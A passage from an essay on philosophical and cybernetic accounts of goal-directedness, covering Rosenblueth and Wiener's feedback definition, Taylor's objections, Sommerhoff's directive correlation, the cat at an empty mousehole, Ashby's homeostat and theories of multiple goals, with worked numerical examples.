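If k is 0.5, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on towards zero. If k is 2.5, they are 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75, and the machine swings further past the lamp every time. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this overshooting with the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious problem at rest, but when she lifts a glass of water to her mouth, her hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback of this kind.

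Some purposeful behaviour is too fast for feedback. When a snake strikes at a frog, the strike is over before signals from the snake's eyes could change it. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore called the strike purposeful but not teleological. Yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, resolves the contradiction by distinguishing between signals from the goal that only start a movement and signals that keep adjusting it. This works, but it gives "feedback" two meanings, and a signal that arrives before the snake moves cannot correct an error in the strike.

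### Richard Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every term in this account. (Charles Taylor, who defended teleological laws, was a different philosopher.) If behaviour is any change relative to an object's surroundings, a stationary milestone behaves whenever a car passes it. This objection does little to weaken the definition of purpose, because purposeful behaviour must be active and the milestone supplies no energy.

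Taylor pointed out that the 1943 paper uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it. In ordinary speech, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, so almost any final condition counts as a correlation. A torpedo that misses and sinks still ends up at a definite distance from the ship, and from every rock on the seabed. "Correlation" can also have the stricter meaning of a constant relationship between *kinds* of thing, but a single run of a single torpedo cannot establish such a relationship.

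Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed the points Taylor had attacked, including their use of "correlation" and their claim that a system may reach a final condition, and remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They still thought that machines could have purposes in the same sense as people. In one of their examples, a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls, instead of a driver, were steering the car.

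Nahas notes that they also changed the definition to include passive purposeful behaviour, which is how a magnetic compass came to count as purposeful. The line between active and passive can depend on where we draw an object's boundary, which is one reason to be wary of it. *The Teleological Mechanism*, an online essay about the 1943 paper, asks whether a plant is passive because its energy comes from the sun or active because it stores that energy before using it. The plant is active under the 1943 definition, which allows for stored energy but gives no rule for how long the energy must be stored.

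In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have explained his own conception of purpose but maintained that fundamental questions remained. One of them concerns feedback. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that critics had mainly attacked the decision to ignore what is inside the object and the use of the word "teleological". Both sides accepted the idea of feedback more or less on intuition.

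Rosenblueth and colleagues used feedback to explain goal-directed behaviour, but their explanation was circular because they defined feedback as control by the error relative to a goal. Taylor suggested a paraphrase without the word "goal", in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it and oppose whatever it is doing. But that also fits simple physical systems like the marble in its bowl. A falling hailstone, for example, meets more air resistance the faster it goes.

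Morton Beckner (1967), in the encyclopedia article *Teleology*, thought this kind of circularity was harmless. An observer can guess the goal and revise the guess, much as in Powers's test. This is a sensible way to find out which goal a missile has, but it assumes we already know what it means for a missile to have a goal. Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, nevertheless defended negative feedback against Taylor as an explanation of what purposiveness is. He argued that evolution explains why feedback systems occur in nature, although evolution is not itself goal-directed.

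### A gun that follows an aircraft

George Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a more exact idea than "correlation". As Beckner explains it, two variables are *directively correlated* with respect to a goal if they meet three conditions:

1. Independence: any value of one variable is compatible with any value of the other.
2. Common cause: the earlier value of some variable helps to determine the values of both. Sommerhoff called this the *coenetic*, or steering, variable.
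3. Success: the values that result are sufficient for the goal.

Suppose an aircraft circles a gun at 2 degrees per second, so that only its bearing matters. Let b₀ be the aircraft's bearing when the gun's sensor reads it, b₁ its bearing one second later, and g₁ the direction in which the gun then points. The correlated variables are b₁ and g₁, the coenetic variable is b₀, and the goal is that g₁ = b₁. The aircraft's motion and the gun's mechanism give

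b₁ = b₀ + 2

g₁ = b₀ + 2

so the gun ends up pointing at the aircraft. The table compares it with a gun that has rusted in place at 32 degrees.

| Aircraft's bearing at the reading | Aircraft one second later | Tracking gun | Rusted gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| 30 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 50 | 52 | 52 | 32 |

If the aircraft happens to be at 30 degrees at the reading, both guns end up pointing at it. But the aircraft's earlier position doesn't affect the rusted gun, so that gun fails the condition of a common cause. If the tracking gun starts at 30 degrees and can turn at most 25 degrees in a second, it succeeds only when b₀ is between 3 and 53. An aircraft that started at 60 degrees would reach 62 in that second, but the gun would reach only 55.

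The variables are independent in the same way as Nagel's governor and engine, because with the motor disconnected, the gun could stay at 90 degrees while the aircraft was at 32.

Sommerhoff counted a directive correlation as purposive behaviour only if the coenetic variable was one of the two correlated variables. It is here, since b₀ and b₁ are both bearings of the aircraft. Suppose instead that the pilot and the gunner both turned to 32 degrees in response to a radio signal. The gun would point at the aircraft, and the two directions would have a common cause, but the gun would not be following the aircraft.

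The gun has to add 2 degrees to its sensor's reading because the aircraft keeps moving. Otherwise it would always point 2 degrees behind. If a shell took ten seconds to arrive, the gun would have to point 20 degrees ahead, and the goal would be a relation between the aircraft and the shell. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such behaviour predictive. Their example was a cat that runs towards the place where a mouse will be. Predictions can fail, which is why Sommerhoff required only that the coenetic variable be *part* of the cause. If the pilot speeds up to 5 degrees per second just after a reading at 30, the aircraft will be at 35 degrees when the gun reaches 32.

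Sommerhoff's conditions do not require negative feedback. The gun can calculate its new direction from one reading of the aircraft, without checking where it is pointing. The snake's strike therefore meets the conditions, because the frog's position just before the strike helps to determine both where the frog will be when the snake's head arrives and where the head goes. But a gun without feedback cannot correct its own faults. If a gear slips by 3 degrees, the gun will point 3 degrees off until somebody repairs it.

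A river passes less demanding tests than Sommerhoff's. It reaches the sea from many starting points and goes around obstacles, so it looks both plastic and persistent. To apply Sommerhoff's test, we can treat flowing downhill as the goal and the directions of the flow and the slope as the two variables. The river fails because these directions, though they always agree, are not independent. Where the ground falls to the south, the water cannot run north unless somebody pumps it. By contrast, anyone can point a gun north when the aircraft is in the south.

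A weathervane is a harder case. The wind's direction a moment ago helps to determine both its current direction and the vane's. These two directions are independent in the sense that a vane with a seized bearing could point anywhere in any wind. So the vane seems to satisfy all three of Sommerhoff's conditions, with pointing into the wind as its goal. Requiring a separate source of energy would exclude the vane, but it would also exclude the greenhouse vent, so anyone who counts the vent as goal-directed may have to count the vane too.

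### Nothing comes out of the hole

The gun always has an aircraft to follow, but a cat crouching in front of a mousehole may be waiting for a mouse that doesn't exist. Tugby takes this example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. Most people would still say that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse, but if a goal is a correlation with another object, a cat at an empty mousehole has nothing to be correlated with. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the similar case of a salmon that swims back towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up.

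Past successes would help identify this cat's goal if it, or cats like it, had caught mice at other holes. But some systems never succeed. The machine that overcorrects by a factor of 2.5 turns towards the lamp at every step and always ends up pointing further away from it. On the compensatory-law account, the machine does not prefer to point at the lamp, and that may be right, even if its builder wanted it to. But the cerebellar patient's hand moves in much the same way, and she is clearly trying to drink.

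Dropping the requirement of success raises a second difficulty. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole could be waiting for a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream, and Scheffler saw no way for a purely behavioural account to determine which. The same problem arises when behaviour succeeds. A missile that hits a ship also reaches a certain longitude, and a rat that presses a lever for food also closes a circuit.

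As with the rat, a disturbance can separate some of these results. If the missile changes course when the ship does, reaching a particular longitude is not its goal. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day and so keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought this benefited them by keeping their oxygen supply constant, while Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something such as avoiding predators. An experimenter can use artificial lights to change the light without changing the oxygen or the predators, and so find out whether the plankton are following the light. If they are, constant light is the goal, even though the plankton benefit from something else.

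Choosing the goal is harder when one result causes the next, as when a cat catches a mouse, eats it and survives the winter. Okasha suspects that calling one link in such a chain *the* goal is partly a matter of convention. Disturbing the system can still narrow the choice. If somebody takes the mouse away as soon as the cat has caught it, and the cat searches for it, then the cat was after more than catching a mouse. This test can't be done on a missile, because the missile is destroyed when it hits its target.

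### If a mouse appeared

One way to explain the cat's goal when the mousehole is empty is to describe what the cat *would* do if a mouse came out. It would pounce, and if it missed, it would give chase. This approach works well for missiles. A missile whose target has already sunk no longer has a target to be related to, but it would turn towards any hot enough object in front of it. However, this makes the missile's goal general, because it prefers to hit a hot object of a certain kind rather than a particular ship. If a salmon recognises its stream by smell, its goal becomes general too, since it would swim up any stream that smelled right.

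For the cat, however, these conditionals pick out too many goals. As Scheffler noted, the cat would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared. The conditionals can also miss the right goal, as in Martin's case of the live wire. In Tugby's example, the cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse emerges, so the cat never chases the mouse.

The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that something has a disposition, such as fragility, if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. If we extended this to goals, the salmon would no longer matter, because owners seldom arrive with one at that moment. But the cat might go to the cream every time. Tugby also describes Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that systematically misses and usually wounds its prey instead of killing it, so wounding would be its goal if we judged goals by the proportion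 of cases.

Part of the trouble is that asking what the cat would do if cream appeared tells us what it likes, but we want to know why it is crouching there. Sommerhoff's idea of a common cause suggests asking instead what would have to be different for the cat to crouch somewhere else. The cat would have crouched beside the stove if the mousehole had been there, but it would have stayed where it was if the cream had been on a different shelf of the refrigerator. Its position depends on signs of mice, not on the cream.

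This also gives the cat an object to be related to, because the hole exists even if the mouse doesn't. But being near the hole can't be the cat's whole goal, because the cat has been there for an hour and is still waiting.

### A goal inside the cat

If the cat has an inner state that represents catching a mouse, that state can exist even if there is no mouse, and it can be about mice rather than cream. Okasha thinks inner representations offer the most promising way to defend goal-directedness as an objective feature of the world. The inner state could work like Powers's reference signal, which the system changes its actual state to match. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. The setting stays the same even if a hill is too steep for the car to reach that speed.

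Experiments can provide evidence about inner states. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose work Okasha discusses, proposed two criteria for telling goal-directed action from habit. A goal-directed action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome, and on whether the action still produces it. A rat may learn to press a lever for food. If it keeps pressing after the experimenter has taught it to dislike the food, the pressing is a habit. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict, since an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what its actions cause.

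A similar experiment could test the cat at the mousehole. The experimenter could feed the cat mice until it wanted no more, and on another day do the same with cream. If the cat abandons the hole only after eating the mice, its crouching depends on how much it wants mice, and the experimenter can discover this even if no mouse comes out of the hole. This would be evidence that something inside the cat links the crouching to mice, but not that the cat has a mental picture of a mouse.

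Powers had a more general reason for looking inside the system. He argued that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects that its actions and other events have on its own inputs, because nothing else can matter to it. On this view, the missile's preferred state is one in which a hot spot is at the centre of its sensor. It hits ships because a hot spot there usually means that a ship is straight ahead.

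This explains why a flare works. But if the missile's goal is to keep a hot spot in the centre, the missile that followed the flare achieved its goal. We can call its course a mistake only if its inner state is about ships and not merely about hot spots. Then we have to explain what makes that state about ships, so we face the same choice between goals when we describe the missile's inner state.

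Another problem, for Tugby, is that it is difficult to see how simple systems could literally have inner states that represent anything. A thermostat's dial might qualify, but a kidney has no obvious equivalent. Growth raises the same problem. Okasha notes that for a tadpole's development to count as goal-directed, something such as the state of its genome would have to represent the adult frog, which is more controversial than saying that an animal's brain represents food.

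The biologist Ernst Mayr had made a related proposal, in which an evolved programme encodes the goal. Nagel objected that observers can't see this programme and yet reliably recognise which processes have goals. Okasha replies that how we recognise a goal-directed process and what makes it goal-directed are separate questions. Okasha still rejects the programme, because what genes do depends too much on their surroundings for the genome to work as a fixed set of instructions.

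An inner goal need not be a stored representation. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary states towards which an animal's sensing and movement tend, and connect these states to the activities by which the animal maintains itself. On this view, we don't have to say what a kidney or a cat represents, but we still have to explain why a cat's waiting at an empty mousehole tends towards a mouse.

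### A useful way of describing

We might instead treat "the cat is trying to catch a mouse" as a useful description that need not correspond to a special kind of fact. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the speaker is claiming. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals.

| Context | Example | What the claim usually means |
|---|---|---|
| The debate about goal-directed processes | A body keeps its temperature steady | The process reliably reaches an end point despite disturbances |
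| The study of animal minds | A scrub jay delays hiding food while other birds are watching | The animal has something like a belief and a desire that explain what it does |
| Evolutionary explanation | A swallow flies south to escape the cold | The behaviour evolved because it helped swallows to survive and reproduce |

A cat waiting at an empty mousehole is the most difficult example in the debate about goal-directed processes, because its waiting reaches no end point. A psychologist can still say that the cat wants a mouse, since this is a claim about the cat's mind and can be true even if the hole is empty. An evolutionary explanation can also be true, because earlier cats may have left more descendants by catching mice at other holes.

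Okasha judges the three contexts differently. He thinks some animals probably do have goals in the psychological sense. He regards goals in evolutionary explanations as a valuable metaphor. For example, a biologist may say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive, although a bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true. The metaphor is useful because most of an organism's traits evolved to serve the same end, its fitness, so the organism often behaves as a single agent with that goal would.

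He is most doubtful about the processes that Nagel and Mayr grouped together. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its stream by quite different mechanisms, and understanding one doesn't help us understand the others. Psychologists have also found that people tend to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these processes have little in common except that they remind us of somebody pursuing a goal.

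The 1943 definition already left room for this view, since it required only that we can *interpret* behaviour as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that this was vague, but they did not think all purposes were a matter of interpretation. They argued that a person who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to her mouth, not a series of muscle contractions, and they called this a physiological fact. Nahas also objects to treating purpose as a mere heuristic. In Nahas's view, an organism's agency is the source of its purposes, and a machine has a purpose only because agents make and use it.

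Treating goals as useful descriptions deals easily with both of Scheffler's difficulties. If we describe the cat as waiting for a mouse, we can predict that it will watch the hole, keep quiet and move if it hears scratching behind another wall. We couldn't predict any of this by describing it as waiting for cream. We can therefore prefer the first description without finding a mouse or looking inside the cat.

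Descriptions that seem useful can still mislead. *Portia* spiders make detours round obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it, and they appear to survey the ground before setting out. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning. At each moment, the spider chooses its direction by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see. An investigator who treated the spiders as planners would have no reason to alter those lines, and so might never discover the rule.

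So even on this view, the choice between goals isn't entirely up to the person describing the system. "It is trying to hit the ship" and "it is keeping a hot spot in the centre of its sensor" lead to the same predictions about a missile until somebody drops a flare, when only the second predicts correctly. If two descriptions led to the same predictions under every possible disturbance, someone who regards goals as useful descriptions would see nothing left to disagree about, while someone who thinks the goal lies inside the system would still want to examine the missile's internal workings.

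## A thermostat, a homeostat and whether one kind of preference is enough

A thermostat has one preferred temperature and one way of reaching it. Its owner can do more. If the heating breaks down, she can light a fire, and if fuel becomes expensive, she can decide to save money and put on a jumper. Someone might therefore think that a thermostat's single preference is too little to make a system teleological, and add one of these requirements:

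- The system must be in its preferred state unusually often and must also correct departures from it.
- It must prefer some means as well as some ends.
- It must have several goals and be able to change between them.

### Being at 20 degrees and returning to it

The loaded die favours six, but it does not return to six if somebody turns it to another face. The next throw may give a six, but the chance is one-half whether the die now shows a three or a six. What a thermostat does next, however, depends on the current temperature, since it runs the heater at 17 degrees and not at 23.

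A regulator can have the opposite combination. Suppose a motor opens the heating valve while the room is below 20 degrees and closes it while the room is above 20, turning faster the further the temperature is from 20. Let x be the room's temperature minus 20. If we ignore the extra heat that a warm room loses through its walls, then

d²x/dt² = −kx

where k depends on the motor. A marble sliding in a bowl without friction obeys the same equation. By the time a cold room has warmed to 20 degrees, the valve is wide open, so the temperature overshoots and the room swings back and forth indefinitely. If it swings between 18 and 22 degrees, then

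x = 2 sin(√k t)

The room is within half a degree of 20 whenever the sine is between −0.25 and 0.25. The share of the time this takes up is

(2/π) × arcsin(0.25) = 0.16

or 16 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if all temperatures between 18 and 22 were equally likely. The temperature changes most slowly where it turns round, so the room spends a third of its time between 18 and 19 degrees and another third between 21 and 22. Judged by frequency, this regulator avoids 20 degrees.

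A defender of the equiprobability account could take the baseline from the room with the regulator disconnected. If that room were equally likely to be at any temperature from 8 to 30 degrees, it would spend less than 5 per cent of its time in any one-degree band, so the 16 per cent that the regulated room spends in the band around 20 degrees would be well above the baseline. But the bands at the two ends of the swing would be further above it, so the account would still rank 20 degrees as less preferred than 18 or 22.

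One can doubt whether the regulator corrects anything. Suppose that opening a door immediately cools the room by one degree. If this happens when the room is at its coldest, the temperature swings between 17 and 23 degrees from then on, and if it happens when the room is at its warmest, the swings shrink to between 19 and 21. The regulator reverses every departure from 20 degrees, but the effect of the door never wears off. With damping that made each full swing half as wide as the one before, the room would stay within half a degree of 20 after two swings, until something disturbed it again.

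Knowing whether feedback is positive or negative also isn't enough to tell whether a system corrects departures, so an investigator has to follow what happens after one. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave an example with two variables, x and y, in which each variable's new value is half the other's old value. The feedback is positive, because an increase in either variable raises the other, but the pair still settles. From (10, 12) it moves to (6, 5), then to (2.5, 3), and dies away to (0, 0). The swinging regulator never settles, even though its feedback is negative.

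Requiring both frequency and correction makes sense if "teleological" is a term of praise for systems that do their job, since the swinging regulator does its job badly. But correction alone seems to be enough to identify the state that a system is directed to. An engineer who saw the record of the swings would conclude that the regulator was directed to 20 degrees and needed damping, and would correctly predict the effect of damping. How often a system is in a given state also depends on other things, such as how often somebody leaves the door open. Rosenblueth and Wiener, who counted a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed, would presumably have accepted the die too, but then we could no longer predict what a system will do after a disturbance from the fact that it is goal-directed.

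### A machine that changes its own connections

If an electrician wires the thermostat's contact the wrong way round, the heater will run in a hot room and stay off in a cold one, and the thermostat cannot correct this. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby used an automatic pilot to make the same point. The pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on its wings. If a mechanic connects them in reverse, the pilot keeps making every small roll bigger, without ever correcting the error.

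Ashby compared this with his homeostat, a machine that Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* dates to the 1940s. If the homeostat were connected to the ailerons in reverse, it would also act wrongly at first. But once the roll had grown past a certain size, its internal connections would start to change, and they would keep changing until it was bringing the plane back to level. Ashby called a system that can do this *ultrastable*.

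The homeostat has two parts. The first is a set of four needles that act on one another through electrical circuits. The second contains a relay and four stepping switches, each with 25 positions. Each position has its own resistor, which affects how the needles influence one another, so the switches provide 25⁴ = 390,625 possible settings. The switches keep moving while current flows through the relay. The current stops when, and only when, the needles are stable near the centres of their scales, so the switches stop only at a setting that keeps the needles there.

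Ashby described this as a power of veto. By themselves, the needles could come to rest at the ends of their scales. But the relay then keeps the switches moving, which changes the conditions that let the needles rest. The whole machine can be in equilibrium only if each part is in equilibrium under the conditions set by the other.

Ashby thought that animals adapt in the same way. An animal's *essential variables* are quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within certain limits for it to survive. A *step-function* is a variable that stays constant for a time and then jumps to a new value, like the position of a switch. The states at which it jumps are its *critical states*, and an animal has to reach these before its essential variables reach their fatal limits. For example, an animal that would die at a body temperature of 30 degrees might change its behaviour at 34, leaving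 time for several attempts. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on ultrastability, summarises Ashby's view as being that ordinary feedback deals with small, frequent disturbances to the main variables, while step changes deal with occasional, lasting changes in the conditions under which the system works.

In one demonstration, Ashby joined three units of the homeostat in a ring, so that unit 1 moved unit 2, unit 2 moved unit 3, and unit 3 moved unit 1. He then reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 3.

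| Stage | Effect of 1 on 2 | Effect of 2 on 3 | Effect of 3 on 1 | What happens to a movement of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | same direction | same direction | opposite | the ring opposes it |
| After Ashby's reversal | same direction | opposite | opposite | the ring adds to it |
| After the switches have moved | opposite | opposite | opposite | the ring opposes it |

Ashby's reversal made the ring unstable. The switches moved until they reached a setting that reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and the ring was stable again.

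In another test, Ashby joined the magnets of two units with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The machine became unstable, and its switches moved until it was stable with the fibre in place. When Ashby gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because the new setting worked only with the fibre.

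### Whether the homeostat prefers its means

The homeostat can return its needles to the centre at many different switch settings. Moving the switches by hand tests whether it prefers any of these settings. Suppose the switches have come to rest at one working setting and somebody turns them to another that works equally well. The needles stay near the centre, no current flows, and the switches stay at the new setting. If somebody turns them to a setting that fails, they move until they reach a working setting, which need not be the original one. The machine therefore offsets departures from the class of working settings, but not from any particular setting within it.

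Counting gives the same answer if every trial is equally likely to be any setting. Suppose that one setting in ten works, or about 39,000 in all. The switches will then need ten trials on average and will stop within 20 trials about 88 per cent of the time. They are equally likely to stop at any of the working settings.

This agrees with *Design for a Brain*, where Ashby defined trial and error by five rules, none of which ranks one means above another. An organism makes trials only when something irritates it. Each trial lasts for a finite time, and trials follow one another for as long as the irritation continues. A new trial differs from the last but is no better, and the process stops at the first trial that brings relief.

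Andrew, who drew on Ashby, also thought that means matter little. He took an example from the sociologist Peter Blau's study of government agencies. When somebody in an office fell ill, friends collected money for flowers, which showed that the patient still belonged to the group. In Andrew's version, the collections were haphazard and some patients got nothing, so the staff set up a "Sunshine Club" to send presents to everyone. The office could also have remained a cohesive group if the director had visited each patient instead. Rudner's count leaves out means too, since it ranks only end states.

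Andrew calls a system *functional* when it reaches its goal through an earlier end state that is necessary for the goal or correlated with it. For example, an analysis that Rudner took from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski connects ritual wailing with group solidarity, and solidarity with the group's survival. If a group could not survive without solidarity, any group that reliably survived would also have to maintain its solidarity. But it would do so because it preferred survival and had no other way to survive, so its solidarity isn't evidence of a second, independent preference.

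A preference for an end can also produce what looks like a preference for a way of acting. Ashby "trained" the homeostat by pushing unit 1 and watching unit 2. Whenever unit 2 moved in the same direction as unit 1, he forced unit 3 to an extreme position, which set the switches moving. Unit 2 moved in the same direction in the first two tests and in the opposite direction in the next three. The machine was built only to keep its needles near the centre, and Ashby had made movement in the same direction incompatible with that. An observer who saw only the last three tests, however, might say that the machine preferred opposite movements.

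The best reason for requiring a preference among means is that blind trial and error can be extremely slow. Suppose a machine has 40 two-way switches, and all of them must be in the right position before anything improves. If it tries one random combination per second, it will need 2⁴⁰ trials on average, which would take about 35,000 years. If it could tell when each switch was right and leave it there, it would need only two trials per switch on average, or 80 seconds in total. An animal that had to start over after every failure would die long before it succeeded. This is a good reason to expect successful systems to favour promising methods, but the slow machine is still directed to its end, even though it is very bad at reaching it.

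Real organisms do seem to favour some means over others. Ashby quoted the zoologist Herbert Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube and draws in food with a current of water. When Jennings added grains of carmine, a red dye, to the current, the animal at first carried on as before, then bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the current, and if that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the grains again, it contracted at once, without first bending or reversing the current. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke away from its tube and swam off.

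Ashby thought *Stentor* behaved much like an ultrastable system, but the usual order of its reactions fits badly with his rule that each new trial is merely different from the last. The animal normally bends before it contracts, so on a frequency account it prefers bending as its first response. This order has an obvious advantage, because *Stentor* can't feed once it has contracted into its tube. If that is why the order exists, the apparent preference among means comes from a second end, getting food, which competes with avoiding the dye. The same may be true of other preferences among means. If two routes to a goal differ in nothing else that matters to the system, it has no reason to favour either.

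### Having several goals

*Stentor* suggests that a teleological system might need more than one end. T. W. Simon's *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* pairs goal-direction with purpose, but Ackoff and Emery put goal-seeking one stage below purposefulness. Roughly, a goal-seeking system can respond in different ways until it produces a particular outcome. A purposeful system can also change the outcome it pursues while its conditions stay the same, so it selects ends as well as means.

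By this standard, the homeostat is goal-seeking but not purposeful, because it can change how it acts but always brings its needles back to the centre. The woman who puts on a jumper to save fuel is purposeful. The ordinary thermostat is not even goal-seeking in this sense, because it has only one response to a cold room and repeats it however badly it works. Many people would still say a thermostat is directed toward a temperature, so Ackoff and Emery's terms seem to mark grades of flexibility above the minimum needed for goal-directedness.

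A single preference can also go a long way towards producing several goals. *Design for a Brain* describes an ultrastable machine that changes its connections whenever the signal it receives goes below 0 or above 10. The signal depends on some outside quantity a and is equal to

5a + b

The machine therefore comes to keep a between −b/5 and 2 − b/5. If b is −20, it keeps a between 4 and 6. Changing b to 5 makes it keep a between −1 and 1. Ashby said that the machine had changed from seeking 5 to seeking 0. In his more practical example, a mobile machine moves towards bright light. With a red filter in front of it, the machine goes to red places and avoids green ones, and with a green filter it does the reverse.

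In both examples the goal in the outside world changes, but the machine prefers the same range of signals throughout. Someone who thinks one preference is enough can therefore explain the change of goal as a change in how that preference is connected to the world. Ashby suggested that sex hormones might work similarly in mammals. A hormone that is either present or absent could switch an animal between two very complicated patterns of behaviour, because the complexity comes from the nervous system rather than the hormone.

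Ackoff and Emery could answer that somebody changed b or swapped the filter, so the machine's conditions did not stay the same. But it's hard to see what would count as the same conditions, because in a deterministic system behaviour changes only if something else has changed. Ashby's example was a drug that slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Similarly, if the woman turns her heating down on a day just like the day before, something in her must be different, such as a memory of her last bill. So "the same conditions" can only mean that the surroundings are the same, or that the system's internal state is the same in the respects somebody chose to describe. A system may therefore be purposeful on a coarse description and not on a finer one.

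Changing goals is not enough to make a system purposeful. A thermostat with a timer might keep a room at 20 degrees by day and 15 at night. Its preferred temperature changes at ten o'clock even if the room and the weather do not, but hardly anyone would say that the thermostat selects its ends. To do that, it would have to change goals on the basis of their merits. But if a system always selects its goals by one standard, such as low fuel bills or its own survival, that standard looks like a single higher preference. If it uses no standard, it is more like the loaded die.

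### Conflict, and knowing when to stop

In their 2025 account, Barandiaran and Rama avoid both extremes by making conflict between goals central. They describe behaviour as an organisation of *sensorimotor schemes*, which are reliable patterns of sensing and moving, such as reaching for a visible object. An organism's goals form what they call a heterarchy, a meshed hierarchy in which goals serve as means to other goals. The heterarchy connects the simplest coordinated movements with the maintenance of the whole organisation. On this view, teleological behaviour consists in managing the tensions between these goals.

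Barandiaran and Rama accept that a single habit has something like a standard of its own. They compare it to a riverbed, which channels the water that deepens it. Each repetition of a habit similarly strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. But they think a lone habit is more like a parasite than a subject. Only a web of habits that depend on one another has an identity of its own, and therefore has conditions under which the whole succeeds or fails.

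They give three minimal requirements for teleological behaviour:

1. The system starts an action in relation to a goal.
2. While acting, it compensates for disturbances or switches to another strategy.
3. It ends the action in a way that makes sense in relation to the goal. It registers success and goes on to something else, persists because the goal is still out of reach, or gives up coherently.

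The thermostat arguably meets the first two, since its contact closes at 19 degrees and the heater runs for longer if somebody opens a window. It is weaker on the third because, although the contact shows a sort of persistence by staying closed in a cold room when the heater is broken, the thermostat cannot give up. The homeostat can't either. Jennings wrote that an organism under attack would go on changing its behaviour until it found relief, "provided such a condition exists". If none of the homeostat's 390,625 settings works, its switches will keep moving until somebody unplugs it. *Stentor* does better because it eventually leaves its tube and makes another elsewhere.

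The strongest argument for requiring several goals is that a system seems to need something else worth doing before it can sensibly give up on a goal. A cat that left a mousehole for no reason would be no more sensible than one that stayed until it starved. But a builder could give the homeostat a rule to stop after a million trials, and the rule could be a good one even if the machine had nothing else to do. Most people would not deny that a machine is goal-directed merely because it lacked such a rule.

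Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a well-known mistake that infants make. In the usual version of the task, which goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, an infant finds a toy several times under one cover, A. The experimenter then hides it under another cover, B, while the infant watches, and the infant often reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant's behaviour is teleological and that the error is a breakdown of coordination within the arrangement of goals and schemes. One could also explain the error with a single goal, if the infant wants only the toy but reaches for A out of habit, like the animal that always turned left in the pen.

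If the infant goes on searching after finding nothing under A, her goal was probably the toy, and reaching for A was a failed means. If she seems content, reaching for A may have become a goal itself. This is a question about the goal of a particular action, like Scheffler's question about the cat, and answering it doesn't establish whether every teleological system must have several goals.

Sometimes a system can satisfy competing aims by combining them. Suppose a heating controller measures discomfort as (20 − T)², where T is the room's temperature, and cost as 4(T − 10), because it is 10 degrees outside. The controller keeps the total as low as possible:

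(20 − T)² + 4(T − 10)

The total is lowest at 18 degrees, so the controller keeps the room there and brings it back if somebody opens a window. In steady conditions, an observer couldn't tell it from an ordinary thermostat set to 18. But if the price of fuel doubles, the 4 becomes an 8 and the preferred temperature falls to 16. Discomfort and cost both affect what the controller does, so in that sense it has two aims, but a single preference for a low total explains all of its behaviour.

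Organisations don't always have such a formula. Andrew describes a car manufacturer in which the engineers want the most durable and powerful car possible, the sales department wants to sell as many as it can, and the accountants want a wide gap between cost and price. These goals conflict, since durability costs money and cheap cars sell better. The firm's own goal is to build a reasonable product and sell it at the greatest profit in the long run. Andrew thinks it can do so if its departments take turns, with one staying where it is, short of its own goal, while another moves towards its goal.

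This is consistent with Ashby's principle that a whole can't be in equilibrium unless all its parts are. A part can be in equilibrium without having reached its own goal, as when a homeostat needle rests at the end of its scale. Similarly, the engineers may run out of money and stop improving the car before they are satisfied with it. Andrew's explanation shows how a teleological system can hold together despite conflicting goals, but she doesn't require it to have such conflicts. A firm with a single department would have none, but it would still be teleological by her definition if it reliably recovered its profits after a bad year.

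## A simulated creature and preferred states as attractors

Dynamical systems theory sometimes lets an investigator find a system's goal, as well as test a proposed one, by using the law of the system's behaviour to predict where the system will end up.

Imagine a large school where every pupil wears a blue or a green cap. Each morning, every pupil thinks of three schoolmates at random and puts on the colour that most of them wore the day before. If a share x of the school wore blue yesterday, a pupil thinks of three blue caps with probability x³ and exactly two with probability 3x²(1 − x). The share in blue today is therefore about

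x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³

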